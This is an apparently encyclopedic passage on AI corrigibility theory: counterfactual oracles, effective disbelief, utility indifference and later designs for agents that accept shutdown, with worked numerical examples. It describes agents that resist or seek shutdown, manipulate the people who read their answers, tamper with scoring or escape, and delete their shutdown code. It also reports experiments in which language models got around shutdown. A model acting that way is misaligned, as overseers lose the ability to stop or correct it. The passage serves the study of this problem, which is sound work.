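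The proof fails if Z is riggable. Suppose the agent can earn 4 if Z does not happen, and Z has a probability of 0.2 unless the agent interferes. The table gives the expected reward of three actions for different values of c.

| | P(Z) | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Z alone | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Make Z more likely | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Prevent Z | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If c is 0, the agent prevents Z, and if c is 10, it tries to bring Z about. An agent that was certain Z could never happen would value all three actions at 4. The new reward gives the same values only if c is also 4, and c would have to change whenever the agent's prospects did.

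Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent's model of the world is accurate, and note that if it isn't, the designer has to apply the method to the agent's own model. An agent that wrongly believed it could influence Z would still try to do so. Their wristband robot example avoids this difficulty by using a random event, the human ID check. A robot that ignores the worlds without a check gives wristbands only to guests it believes are old enough.

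### Bets and evidence

An agent with effective disbelief does not protect anything in the worlds it ignores. If Z is a coin landing heads, the agent will accept a bet that wins £1 on tails and loses £1 million on heads, even if it knows that the coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000. Even if nobody offers a bet, the agent will cancel any insurance that pays out only on heads and use up any supplies that would be needed only then. A commenter on one of Armstrong's proposals objected that such an agent would give up anything in the likely worlds for some gain in the unlikely ones. That follows from the theorem, so a designer can use the method safely only if the agent can do little harm when Z happens.

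The agent may also find out that Z has happened. Suppose the coin is fair and a camera that is wrong once in a million times shows that it landed heads. The agent then gives tails a probability of about one in a million, but it still bets on tails, because its choice affects its reward only if the camera is wrong. It may also spend time looking for a fault in the camera. The agent that disbelieved in Kennedy's assassination looked for a conspiracy in the same way, and the theorem implies that accurate beliefs would not have changed its behaviour. If the agent has no doubt about the camera, every action is worth c, and its choice depends on how its program breaks ties.

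### False thermodynamic miracles

Armstrong proposed a method he called false thermodynamic miracles to get around the problem of evidence. The aim is to build an agent that acts as if a particular message will not arrive but works normally if it does. If the designer only made the agent ignore the worlds in which the message arrives, the agent would look for faults in its sensors when the message arrived.

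Armstrong instead makes the agent ignore the worlds in which the message travels undisturbed. Suppose the message is "ON", sent down a wire as a string of 100 bits. There is a minute chance that physical noise will overwrite it with random bits, an event called the "thermodynamic miracle". The agent receives its ordinary utility if noise overwrites the message and a constant if it does not. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses a similar arrangement, with a wire that runs through an unstable gas, to make it slightly uncertain whether an AI will be switched on.

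Before the message arrives, the agent knows it will almost certainly receive "ON". But in the worlds that affect its choice, the message consists of random bits, which have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of spelling "ON". The agent therefore plans for some other message.

When "ON" arrives, the agent knows the signal almost certainly came through undisturbed. Its actions matter only if noise replaced "ON" with an identical "ON", so it acts as if that had happened. The two cases look the same from then on, and the agent has no reason to doubt its senses. It makes the same plans as an agent with an ordinary utility function, except that it may first have to undo its preparations for a different message.

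With this design, the agent would still make bad bets. Before the message arrives, it would risk almost 10³⁰ pounds to win one pound by betting that the message will not be "ON". It would also bet at any odds that noise will overwrite the signal.

### Leftover weight

The method also requires the agent to ignore the other worlds almost perfectly, which is hard if the worlds that count are improbable. Suppose they have a probability of 0.0001, and the designer has reduced the weight of the ignored worlds to 0.001 rather than to zero. The influence of each group is its probability multiplied by its weight:

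- Worlds that count: 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001.
- Ignored worlds: 0.9999 × 0.001 = 0.0009999.

The worlds the agent is meant to ignore have about ten times as much influence as the worlds that count. An agent that ignored them completely would take an action that gains 5 in the worlds that count and loses 1 in the others. This agent refuses, because it weighs a gain of 0.0005 against a loss of about 0.001.

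The worlds in which the event does not happen have an effective probability of only about 0.09. To raise it to 0.99, the designer would have to reduce w to about one in a million. Some weight could remain by accident if the agent learned its utility function from examples, because the learned function might vary slightly with the agent's actions where it should be constant.

Thermodynamic miracles need far greater precision. If noise overwrites the message with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, then once "ON" has arrived, the probability of the worlds that count is about 10⁻⁴⁸. Any leftover weight has to be much smaller than that. Rounding is also a problem, because computers usually store such numbers to about 16 significant digits. If the constant is 1, adding a term of 10⁻⁴⁸ leaves the total at exactly 1, and every action appears equally good. The programmer could avoid this by setting the constant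 to 0 or by calculating expected utility only over the worlds that count.

### The counterfactual oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions, but it may still be able to manipulate the people who read its answers. It might persuade them to release it, or cause a company to fail by predicting the failure and scaring off investors. Armstrong suggested that designers should, by default, pass an oracle's answers through a random process that makes the oracle act as if nobody will read them.

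*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and O'Rourke, develops this into a design called the counterfactual oracle. Each question starts a new episode:

1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small.
3. If there is no erasure, the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and then people read the answer.
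4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the event in question and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore I · S(F, o), where F is the quantity to be predicted, o is the answer, S scores the answer's accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. This is effective disbelief with c = 0, where the ignored event is somebody reading the answer.

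The score must follow a proper scoring rule, under which the oracle expects the highest score when it reports the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², where o is the oracle's answer. Suppose F is a company's profit, which will be 4 or 8 with equal probability. An answer of 6 scores −4 in either case, while an answer of 8 scores −16 or 0, for an average of −8. The oracle does best by answering 6. Because it is scored only when its answer is erased, it reports the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

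Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle. An oracle that received the maximum reward for escaping would always give that answer. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from giving it, because its episode has ended by the time anyone could be persuaded. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other one.

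This works only if the oracle can neither influence nor predict the erasure. Scores under the rule above are never positive, so an oracle that could influence the random process would prevent erasures to get the reward of 0. An oracle that knew people were going to read an answer would expect a reward of 0 whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to be accurate.

### What the answers describe

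The answers are predictions about a world in which nobody reads them, which is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want the predictions to be self-defeating, because we hope to prevent whatever the oracle predicts. But the answer can be badly wrong if people's reactions to it change the outcome in ways that matter to the questioner.

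Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when no prediction was published. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, using only the episodes with erasures. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error about the profits that followed published predictions did not. For a company that would have made 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, and publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8. If the network has learned perfectly and every company is equally likely to come up, the mean squared error for published predictions is about 19.

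Armstrong later compared several designs in a simulation. On each of its 10,000 turns, an oracle predicted a number between −5 and 5, and the published prediction influenced the number that followed. He also made predictions very close to 2.5 perfectly accurate, to represent an oracle that cheats by hacking the set-up or tricking a human.

- An oracle that tried 101 possible predictions and kept the one with the smallest error found the cheat and repeated it.
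- An oracle restricted to the 11 whole numbers could not use the cheat. It settled on −2 or −3, with an average squared error of 1.
- An oracle that averaged all past outcomes, as if its predictions had no effect on them, settled on 4 in 69.3% of 1,000 runs, with an average squared error of 16. In the other runs, it got stuck at −5.
- The counterfactual oracle also averaged past outcomes, but only from turns with an erasure, which happened one time in ten and replaced the published number with 0. It quickly settled on 1, the correct average for those turns.

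The counterfactual oracle gained nothing from the cheat, which worked only if the prediction was published. Its answer was again wrong for the world in which people read it, because in Armstrong's formula publishing a prediction of 1 leads to an average outcome of 2. Both experiments support the argument about incentives, but they used simple programs that could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

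An alternative is to ask for a prediction that remains true after people read it. For the company that would have made 6, that prediction is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, warns that a question may have many such answers, and that any rule for choosing among them could let the system steer events towards a goal. In Armstrong's simulation, both −2 and 4 are self-consistent. Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence people and instead proposes removing its choice between the possible answers.

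### The cost in training signal

The oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. If 1% of episodes have an erasure, it needs 50,000 episodes on average to get 500 scores. It also has to wait for the outcome of each prediction, so a prediction of a share price in three months can't be scored until then. More frequent erasures would speed up learning, but people would get to read fewer answers. The designers can lessen this trade-off by asking many questions in one episode and adding up the scores.

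Answers to some questions are expensive to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody will test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer.

The zeros from the other episodes can also mislead a learning algorithm. Under the squared-error rule, a perfect prediction scores 0. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle gets that same score in 99% of episodes, however bad its answers are. Better answers still score higher on average, but the difference is hard to detect. In an online discussion of the design, a critic argued that the oracle might never learn the right thing. Another participant replied that the algorithm could skip the episodes without an erasure, and the critic agreed that this would work.

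The same critic worried that an untrained oracle might produce a dangerous message by chance while people were reading nearly all its answers. Another commenter thought this extremely unlikely, because nothing in the training would push the oracle towards such a message. Training the oracle on past data before use would also shorten the period of poor answers.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. This avoids wasting real answers, but the oracle then depends on its model of what would happen if nobody read its answers, and there are no real erased episodes to check that model against.

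### Other ways the oracle can fail

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system learns by comparing its outputs with correct answers, and an erasure selects an episode for this purpose. Because the selection is random and happens after the oracle has answered, the training episodes do not differ systematically from those in which people read the answers. An oracle that behaves well in training should therefore behave well in use. Even so, the post argues that Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their oracles as safe was misleading.

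Erasing an oracle's answer doesn't stop other AIs from influencing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the original oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. A commenter pointed out that the same problem could arise without anyone breaking this rule, if several groups built oracles to predict the stock market and erased their answers at different times. Each oracle would learn from outcomes that the others had influenced.

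*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a similar approach for models that predict what would follow from a given set of observations. The user describes a world in which people have committed to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator gives a certain result. The model might still assign some probability to the numbers not being random, and no description can rule this out. Other AIs in the described world could also affect the model's predictions, so the paper concludes that this world should contain no powerful AI systems.

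The automated scoring system is another weak point. Critics of the counterfactual oracle objected that a sufficiently capable oracle might tamper with the system during an erasure, when nobody is allowed to look at the answer. A defender replied that the risk should be much smaller if the system only measures the distance between a stored answer and an independently obtained result. An oracle might also correctly predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of the scoring, and give answers that suit the new controller.

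Finally, training may not produce an oracle that cares only about its score in the current episode. An oracle that also cared about later episodes could have a reason to escape, because an answer that earned nothing now might help its successors score well. The erasures would not remove this incentive, since the oracle would care about what happens after people read its answer.

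## Giving shutdown and continued operation equal value

If an agent ignored every world in which it received a shutdown command, it would have no reason to resist the command. It would also have no reason to obey, because all its actions would have the same utility once the command arrived. Utility indifference replaces this constant utility with an offset, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the command comes but still has preferences about what to do afterwards.

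### The shutdown problem

An agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. Even without a survival instinct, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can work out that it will make fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off. Programming it to stop when somebody presses a button may not help, since an agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to delete that instruction.

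Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study a small version of this problem, in which the only correction is a shutdown button, and set five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
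3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises its normal utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later reduced the list to three requirements: the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the rule against causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

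Thorstad also doubts that existing evidence shows the problem is likely to cause catastrophe. In the most comprehensive experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad objects that the experiment used a single harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. These objections reasonably limit what the experiment can show about catastrophes, but they don't affect the mathematical problem, which concerns agents that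 maximise expected utility.

### Shutdown values that are too low or too high

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its utility function equals its normal utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, if somebody does. U_S gives a high score for shutting down and a low score for anything else.

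Suppose running is worth 100 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can use its first action to reduce the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either interference takes effort away from its work, so running is then worth only 99. The table gives the expected utility of each first action for three shutdown values.

| | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 100 | Shutdown worth 300 |
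|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Make a press less likely | 0.1 | 89.1 | 99.1 | 119.1 |
| Make a press more likely | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 279.9 |

The agent resists the button if shutdown is worth 0 and seeks it if shutdown is worth 300. It leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 97.75 and 100.25.

Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues generalises the first of these failures. Suppose an action lowers the chance of a press at some cost to the agent's normal work. There is then always a shutdown value low enough to make the agent take that action. Their proof gives the threshold as

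v − pχ/δ,

where v is the value of running after the interference, χ is the cost, p is the chance that nobody presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and δ is the increase in that chance. In the example, this is 99 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 97.75. Raising the cost to 30 lowers the threshold to 32.5, so an agent that gives shutdown a value of 0 would still interfere.

Conversely, Theorem 2 shows that for any costly action that makes a button press more likely, some shutdown value is high enough to make the agent take that action. This could be dangerous if the agent can't reach the button itself, because it might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press the button.

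In this simple model, the designer can satisfy both requirements by setting the value of shutdown to the most the agent could get by running, which is 100. The margin for error shrinks as interference reduces the agent's utility by less. If interference reduces it by 0.01 instead of 1, the safe range is only about 99.98 to 100.003.

A fixed value for shutdown also stops working when the agent learns something that changes the expected value of continuing to operate. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A blue box contains $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and a red box contains $50. The player gets the red box if anyone presses a button within five minutes, and the blue box otherwise. The player is indifferent at first, because both boxes have an expected value of $50. If an attendant then uncovers the coin, the player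 wants someone to press the button if it shows tails, and wants to prevent that if it shows heads.

Designers might instead penalise the agent for interfering with the button. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because the agent would still want to influence the button and would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition did not cover. They want an agent that has no reason to search for them.

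Thornley's work suggests that the difficulty does not depend on the details of their model. His theorem, as Thorstad presents it, covers agents that can prevent a press of the shutdown button, cause one, or leave the button alone. Such an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and reliably causes the press if it prefers what it expects to get after one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from its later choices, and does not care about manipulating the button for its own sake.

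### Armstrong's construction

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed an offset that stays correct as the agent learns. Arbital describes his report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem.

Armstrong imagines a person who keeps a finger on a detonator while watching an AI. An AI that wanted to take over would normally stop the person or disable the detonator first. He therefore puts a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the button and the explosives. If somebody presses the button, X almost always comes out as 1 and sets off the explosives, but it has a small chance of coming out as 0, in which case nothing happens. The AI's utility function makes it indifferent between the two results.

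His accompanying post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, supposes that a takeover has a 1% chance of failing for other reasons if the AI leaves the person alone, and a 2% chance if it overpowers or distracts them first. Suppose also that success is worth 100, that failure and destruction are worth 0, and that X equals 1 with a probability of 0.99. An ordinary AI values a takeover at 98 if it overpowers or distracts the person first, and at 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 if it leaves them alone. An indifferent AI values being blown up as highly as the explosives failing, so it values a takeover that leaves the person alone at 99. It therefore attempts the takeover without interfering with the person, and the explosives almost certainly destroy it.

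The offset doesn't discourage the takeover. A commenter pointed out that the AI would attempt a takeover whenever cooperation was worth less than 99. Another argued that an AI disregarding the explosives would still try not to alarm the person, who might have other ways of stopping it. Armstrong conceded that the example wasn't ideal, but thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people more time.

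Armstrong first considered adding the same offset to the utility of every world in which X = 1, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could break the agent's indifference. Bostrom's example has four equally likely worlds, which the table divides between two possible histories before X.

| History before X | Result of X | Original utility | With a single offset | With an offset for each history |
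|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average original utility is 1 if X = 0 and 0 if X = 1, so a single offset of 1 makes the averages equal. But if the agent learns that it is in the first history, it expects 2 from X = 0 and 1 from X = 1, so it now prefers X = 0.

Armstrong's solution was to group together worlds that have the same history up to X, and to calculate a separate offset for each group. Each group E has a part E₁ in which X = 1 and a part E₀ in which X = 0. If U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the utilities the agent expects in those parts, the new utility of a world w in E₁ is

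v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

All other worlds keep their original utility, including those in which X never happens. Nothing the agent observes before X can distinguish between the two parts of a group, so new information either rules out the whole group or leaves both parts possible. The offset remains correct in either case. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X do not depend on the probability that X = 1.

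The grouping also handles the earlier case in which someone the agent dislikes bets on X. Worlds with the bet have a different history from worlds without it, so they get their own offset. Similarly, if somebody promises the agent 10 extra units of utility when X = 0, U(E₀) rises by 10, and the offset gives the agent the same 10 when X = 1. If the promise applies to X = 1 instead, U(E₁) rises by 10 and the offset cancels the gain.

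Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X because the probabilities of its outcomes should not change as the agent learns. If the agent could find out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, it would have to calculate U(E₀) from worlds with a total probability of zero, and its program might fail. A measurement that is independent of everything before it also makes the design easier to check, because the two averages should be equal for any collection of histories. The designers can therefore test the offset using coarse categories they understand, without following the agent's whole utility function.

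### The corrective term

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model, but left out the random event. Their version directly compares worlds in which the programmers press the button with worlds in which they do not. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and f(a) is the corrective term:

f(a) = E[U_N | ¬Press; a] − E[U_S | Press; a].

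The first part is a bonus that compensates the agent for what it would have expected to gain by continuing to run. The second part subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down, so that it has no incentive to seek shutdown.

f(a) does not depend on the agent's second action, so it cannot affect the agent's choice once somebody has pressed the button. The agent then chooses the action that U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

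The agent chooses its first action to maximise

P(Press; a) · (E[U_S | Press; a] + f(a)) + P(¬Press; a) · E[U_N | ¬Press; a].

Substituting the formula for f(a) cancels the two U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | ¬Press; a] in the bracket. The agent expects this same amount with or without a press, and the two probabilities sum to 1, so the whole expression reduces to

E[U_N | ¬Press; a].

The agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 100, and each kind of interference is worth 99. The result is the same whether U_S scores shutdown at 0, 100 or 300, because the corrective term changes to compensate. Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that the agent will not give up any normal utility solely to change the chance of a press.

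*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to another casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one, so the player should put all the money in the red box and has no reason to care how the coin lands.

### The lottery ticket

The agent maximises its expected utility in the worlds where nobody presses the button, so it can benefit by changing which worlds those are. Suppose running is worth 100. Buying a lottery ticket lowers the agent's utility by 1 and gives it a one-in-a-million chance of winning a prize worth 1,000. An ordinary agent values buying the ticket at 99 + 0.000001 × 1,000 = 99.001, which is less than 100, so it does not buy one.

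An agent with the corrective term can buy the ticket and build a device that presses its shutdown button if the ticket loses. If nobody else is going to press the button, it will go unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the expected normal utility without a press is 99 + 1,000 = 1,099. The corrective term makes the agent expect 1,099 if the button is pressed too. The agent therefore values the ticket as a sure win, and it buys the ticket and builds the device even though it will almost certainly lose and shut down.

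Soares and colleagues give a simpler version in which a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the toss is worth 10. They compare this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it.

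The agent can also gain by preventing a press. If the arm already exists and presses the button on heads, the agent's expected utility if the button is not pressed is 0, and it removes the arm to raise this value to 5. Similarly, an agent might expect its programmers to shut it down after an event that it considers very good but they find alarming, which would give it a reason to change their minds. If it wanted a press after bad news but could not reach the button, it could commit itself to destructive behaviour that would make the programmers press it. The corrective term was supposed to remove incentives to cause or prevent shutdown, but these cases show that both can remain.

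Using fixed weights doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital describes an agent that always gives weight 0.75 to its expected normal utility without a press and 0.25 to its expected shutdown utility after one, whatever the real chance of a press. This agent has no reason to make a press more or less likely for its own sake. But if an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if it strikes. The agent then acts as if it had reduced the chance of a strike to 25%. In the same way, it can treat a lottery ticket as having a 75% chance of winning.

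### A signal that might not get through

A commenter on Armstrong's 2010 post had already suggested a lottery exploit, using a ticket with a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of winning 99. The ticket's expected value is zero, but an agent that arranged to die if it lost would value it at 99. Armstrong replied that his design did not allow this, because the agent would already have lost the lottery before X happened. The loss would be the same whether X was 1 or 0, so the offset could not replace it with a win.

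To add this protection to the 2015 model, suppose the button sends its command along a wire, and random noise has a one-in-a-million chance of blocking the signal. The agent uses U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. The corrective term now compares that case with the case in which somebody presses the button and noise blocks the signal:

f(a) = E[U_N | Press, blocked; a] − E[U_S | Press, not blocked; a].

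The expected utility of the first action becomes

P(¬Press; a) · E[U_N | ¬Press; a] + P(Press; a) · E[U_N | Press, blocked; a].

The agent no longer acts as if nobody will press the button. Instead, it acts as if the signal will fail whenever somebody does.

If the agent buys the lottery ticket and builds the device, it has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, which gives it 1,099. If the ticket loses, the device presses the button, and the agent acts as if it will keep running with a losing ticket, which is worth 99. The average is 99.001, the same as without the device, so the agent does not buy the ticket.

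This requires the noise to be independent of everything else, including the agent's actions. If the agent could control the noise, it could make sure somebody pressed the button and then block the signal only if its ticket won. It would then value the ticket at 1,099 again.

Even if the noise is independent, the agent behaves as if it had a false belief about the signal. Suppose it has £1 million, values money in proportion to the amount, and meets a businessperson with £10 million. The agent offers to have its own button pressed and to bet that noise will block the signal. It will pay its £1 million if the signal gets through, and the businessperson will pay £10 million if noise blocks it.

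The businessperson gains about £999,990 on average, so they accept the bet. The agent acts as if noise is certain to block the signal, so it treats the bet as a sure gain of £10 million, but it almost certainly loses everything. To make the bet pay, the agent also has to arrange for somebody to press its button, which violates the third requirement again.

Soares and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong's version can lead an agent to accept bad gambles. Effective disbelief has the same weakness, because the agent would give up anything in the worlds it ignored.

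### What an indifferent agent neglects

The fourth requirement is that the agent should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands, but the corrective term gives it no incentive to meet this requirement. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. The agent can make the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button, but this takes slightly more work. Suppose the safe software gives a normal utility of 100 and the unsafe software 100.01. U_S scores a safe stop at 50 and out-of-control machinery at −1,000,000.

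| | Normal utility without a press | U_S after a press | Corrective term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe software | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Unsafe software | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100.01 | 100.01 |

The agent writes the unsafe software to gain 0.01 because the corrective term fully compensates it for the disaster that would follow a press of the shutdown button. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss in U_S.

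The same problem arises when there are several ways to shut down. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* imagines an AI that controls drones around the world. Its designers would want it to land the drones before switching itself off, and could give a careful shutdown a higher score than one that lets them crash. But the AI will not prepare for a careful shutdown if doing so interferes with its normal work.

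Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility in the offset. Anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the offset by the same amount, so a self-modifying agent has no reason to keep its shutdown code if removing it brings the slightest advantage. The designers could try recalculating the offset at each step without letting the agent count future changes to it, but the agent would then disapprove of the offsets its future selves would use and have a reason to prevent their use.

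Armstrong thought that a self-improving AI would probably replace one indifferent utility function with another, though he warned that this was not guaranteed. Even if he was right, an agent could remain indifferent to shutdown while deleting the code it needed to shut down.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to look after the button. It will not give up utility to repair a broken one, and it will cut the button's wire if that is the most convenient way to lay a cable. Theorem 4 only rules out giving up utility to influence the button, and here the interference is a side effect of getting something the agent wants. If two actions have exactly the same normal utility, the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent will choose, even if one of them disables the button.

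The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the compensation makes shutdown and continued operation equally valuable only once the agent has reached a state where somebody could press the button. The agent may still prefer a route that avoids all such states, or turn itself into an agent without a button.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that people need to be able to give the right instruction. An indifferent agent need not tell its users that it is about to do something they would want to stop, even if it knows they have misunderstood its plans. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly objects that indifference removes some incentives concerning shutdown but does not ensure that the agent is honest or that it passes on its obedience to its successors.

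All these designs also need a suitable U_S, and Soares and colleagues consider writing one difficult in itself. An agent on a single computer could save its state to disk and turn off the power, but an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once. Dismantling the building first might keep parts of the agent active for days.

Soares and colleagues found that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that only maximises its normal utility until somebody presses the button will not use any resources to keep its successors obedient. If it must keep them obedient whatever else it has to give up, it may waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that they would shut down. The designer must therefore decide how much normal utility the agent should sacrifice for this purpose. Later designs, including a variant called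 causal indifference, try to make the agent prepare for shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to satisfy the other four requirements and to address obedient successors through an extension.

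## Later designs for agents that accept shutdown

An agent with the corrective term can gain by arranging for someone to press its shutdown button if it gets bad news, and it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Jessica Taylor and Koen Holtman tried to fix these faults by changing how the agent calculates what it would get with and without a press. Elliott Thornley instead does not require the agent to rank running for a long time against running for a short time.

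### Causal indifference

The agent in the earlier example buys a lottery ticket and builds a device to press its button if the ticket loses. The corrective term depends on how well the agent does in the worlds where the button isn't pressed, and in those worlds the ticket has won. But if someone from outside held the button up whatever the device did, the ticket would almost always lose, because holding the button up doesn't affect the lottery.

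The usual notation for an outside intervention of this kind is do(¬Press). Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, analyses an agent that chooses its first action a to maximise

q · E[U_N | do(¬Press); a] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(Press); a],

where U_N is its normal utility function, U_S is its shutdown utility function, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference. The weights don't depend on the real chance of a press, so the agent gains nothing by changing that chance.

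The design also has a physical version. A hidden random event has a tiny chance of jamming the button so that nobody can press it, and an equally tiny chance of pressing it automatically. The agent's utility is based on U_N in the first case and U_S in the second, and is 0 in all other cases. The agent therefore has effective disbelief in the ordinary worlds, where pressing the button has an effect. In the two cases that affect its utility, pressing or guarding the button changes nothing.

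The table applies the formula to two cases from the original design, with q set to 1/2. Running normally is worth 100, and a safe shutdown is worth 50 with or without a ticket.

| | U_N with the button held up | U_S with the button pressed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work with safe software | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Lottery ticket and device | 99.001 | 50 | 74.5005 |
| Unsafe software | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | about −499,950 |

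The ticket again has its true value of 99.001 under U_N, so the agent doesn't buy it. The agent also writes the safe software, because the formula adds the shutdown utility, whereas the corrective term subtracted it.

The formula also handles Arbital's asteroid example. In that example, an agent with fixed weights commits to pressing its button if an asteroid strikes, then acts as if this had made the strike less likely. If somebody holds the button up from outside, the chance of a strike is still 99%, so the agent gains nothing by making the commitment.

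Taylor expects an agent of this kind to gather resources and postpone important decisions until it knows whether anybody has pressed the button, because that determines which utility function it should pursue.

### The size of the shutdown penalty

Because causal indifference adds U_N and U_S, their relative scale matters. Carey and Everitt set U_S to −k if the agent fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds, and prove that a large enough k makes the agent obey if some obedient policy exists. In their proof, k must be more than twice the most utility the agent can expect from its normal work, divided by the chance that it fails to shut down when told to. If its normal work is worth at most 100, a k above 20,000 is enough to rule out a policy with a 1% chance of failure, and a k above 2 million is enough to rule out one with a 0.01% chance.

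A large k also makes the agent spend more on reliability. With equal weights and a k of 20,000, it would give up 20 units of normal utility to lower the chance of a failed shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point. The designer still has to decide how much work to sacrifice for obedience, and k is where that decision enters the formula. (The ranked utility terms in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* are another way to give shutdown priority.)

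### What causal indifference leaves open

Like the original design, causal indifference does not ensure that people give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt call a person vigilant if that person asks for shutdown whenever they can expect to be worse off if the agent keeps running. Their proof that causal indifference is safe assumes that the agent's best policy keeps people vigilant, and they give an example in which the best policy does not.

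In the example, a person wants the agent to shut down half of the time. They ask for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation brings the agent a slightly higher reward, so it manipulates them. The person's expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent always shut down. Causal indifference removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the person to change the instruction, but it does not penalise manipulation that increases its reward for some other reason.

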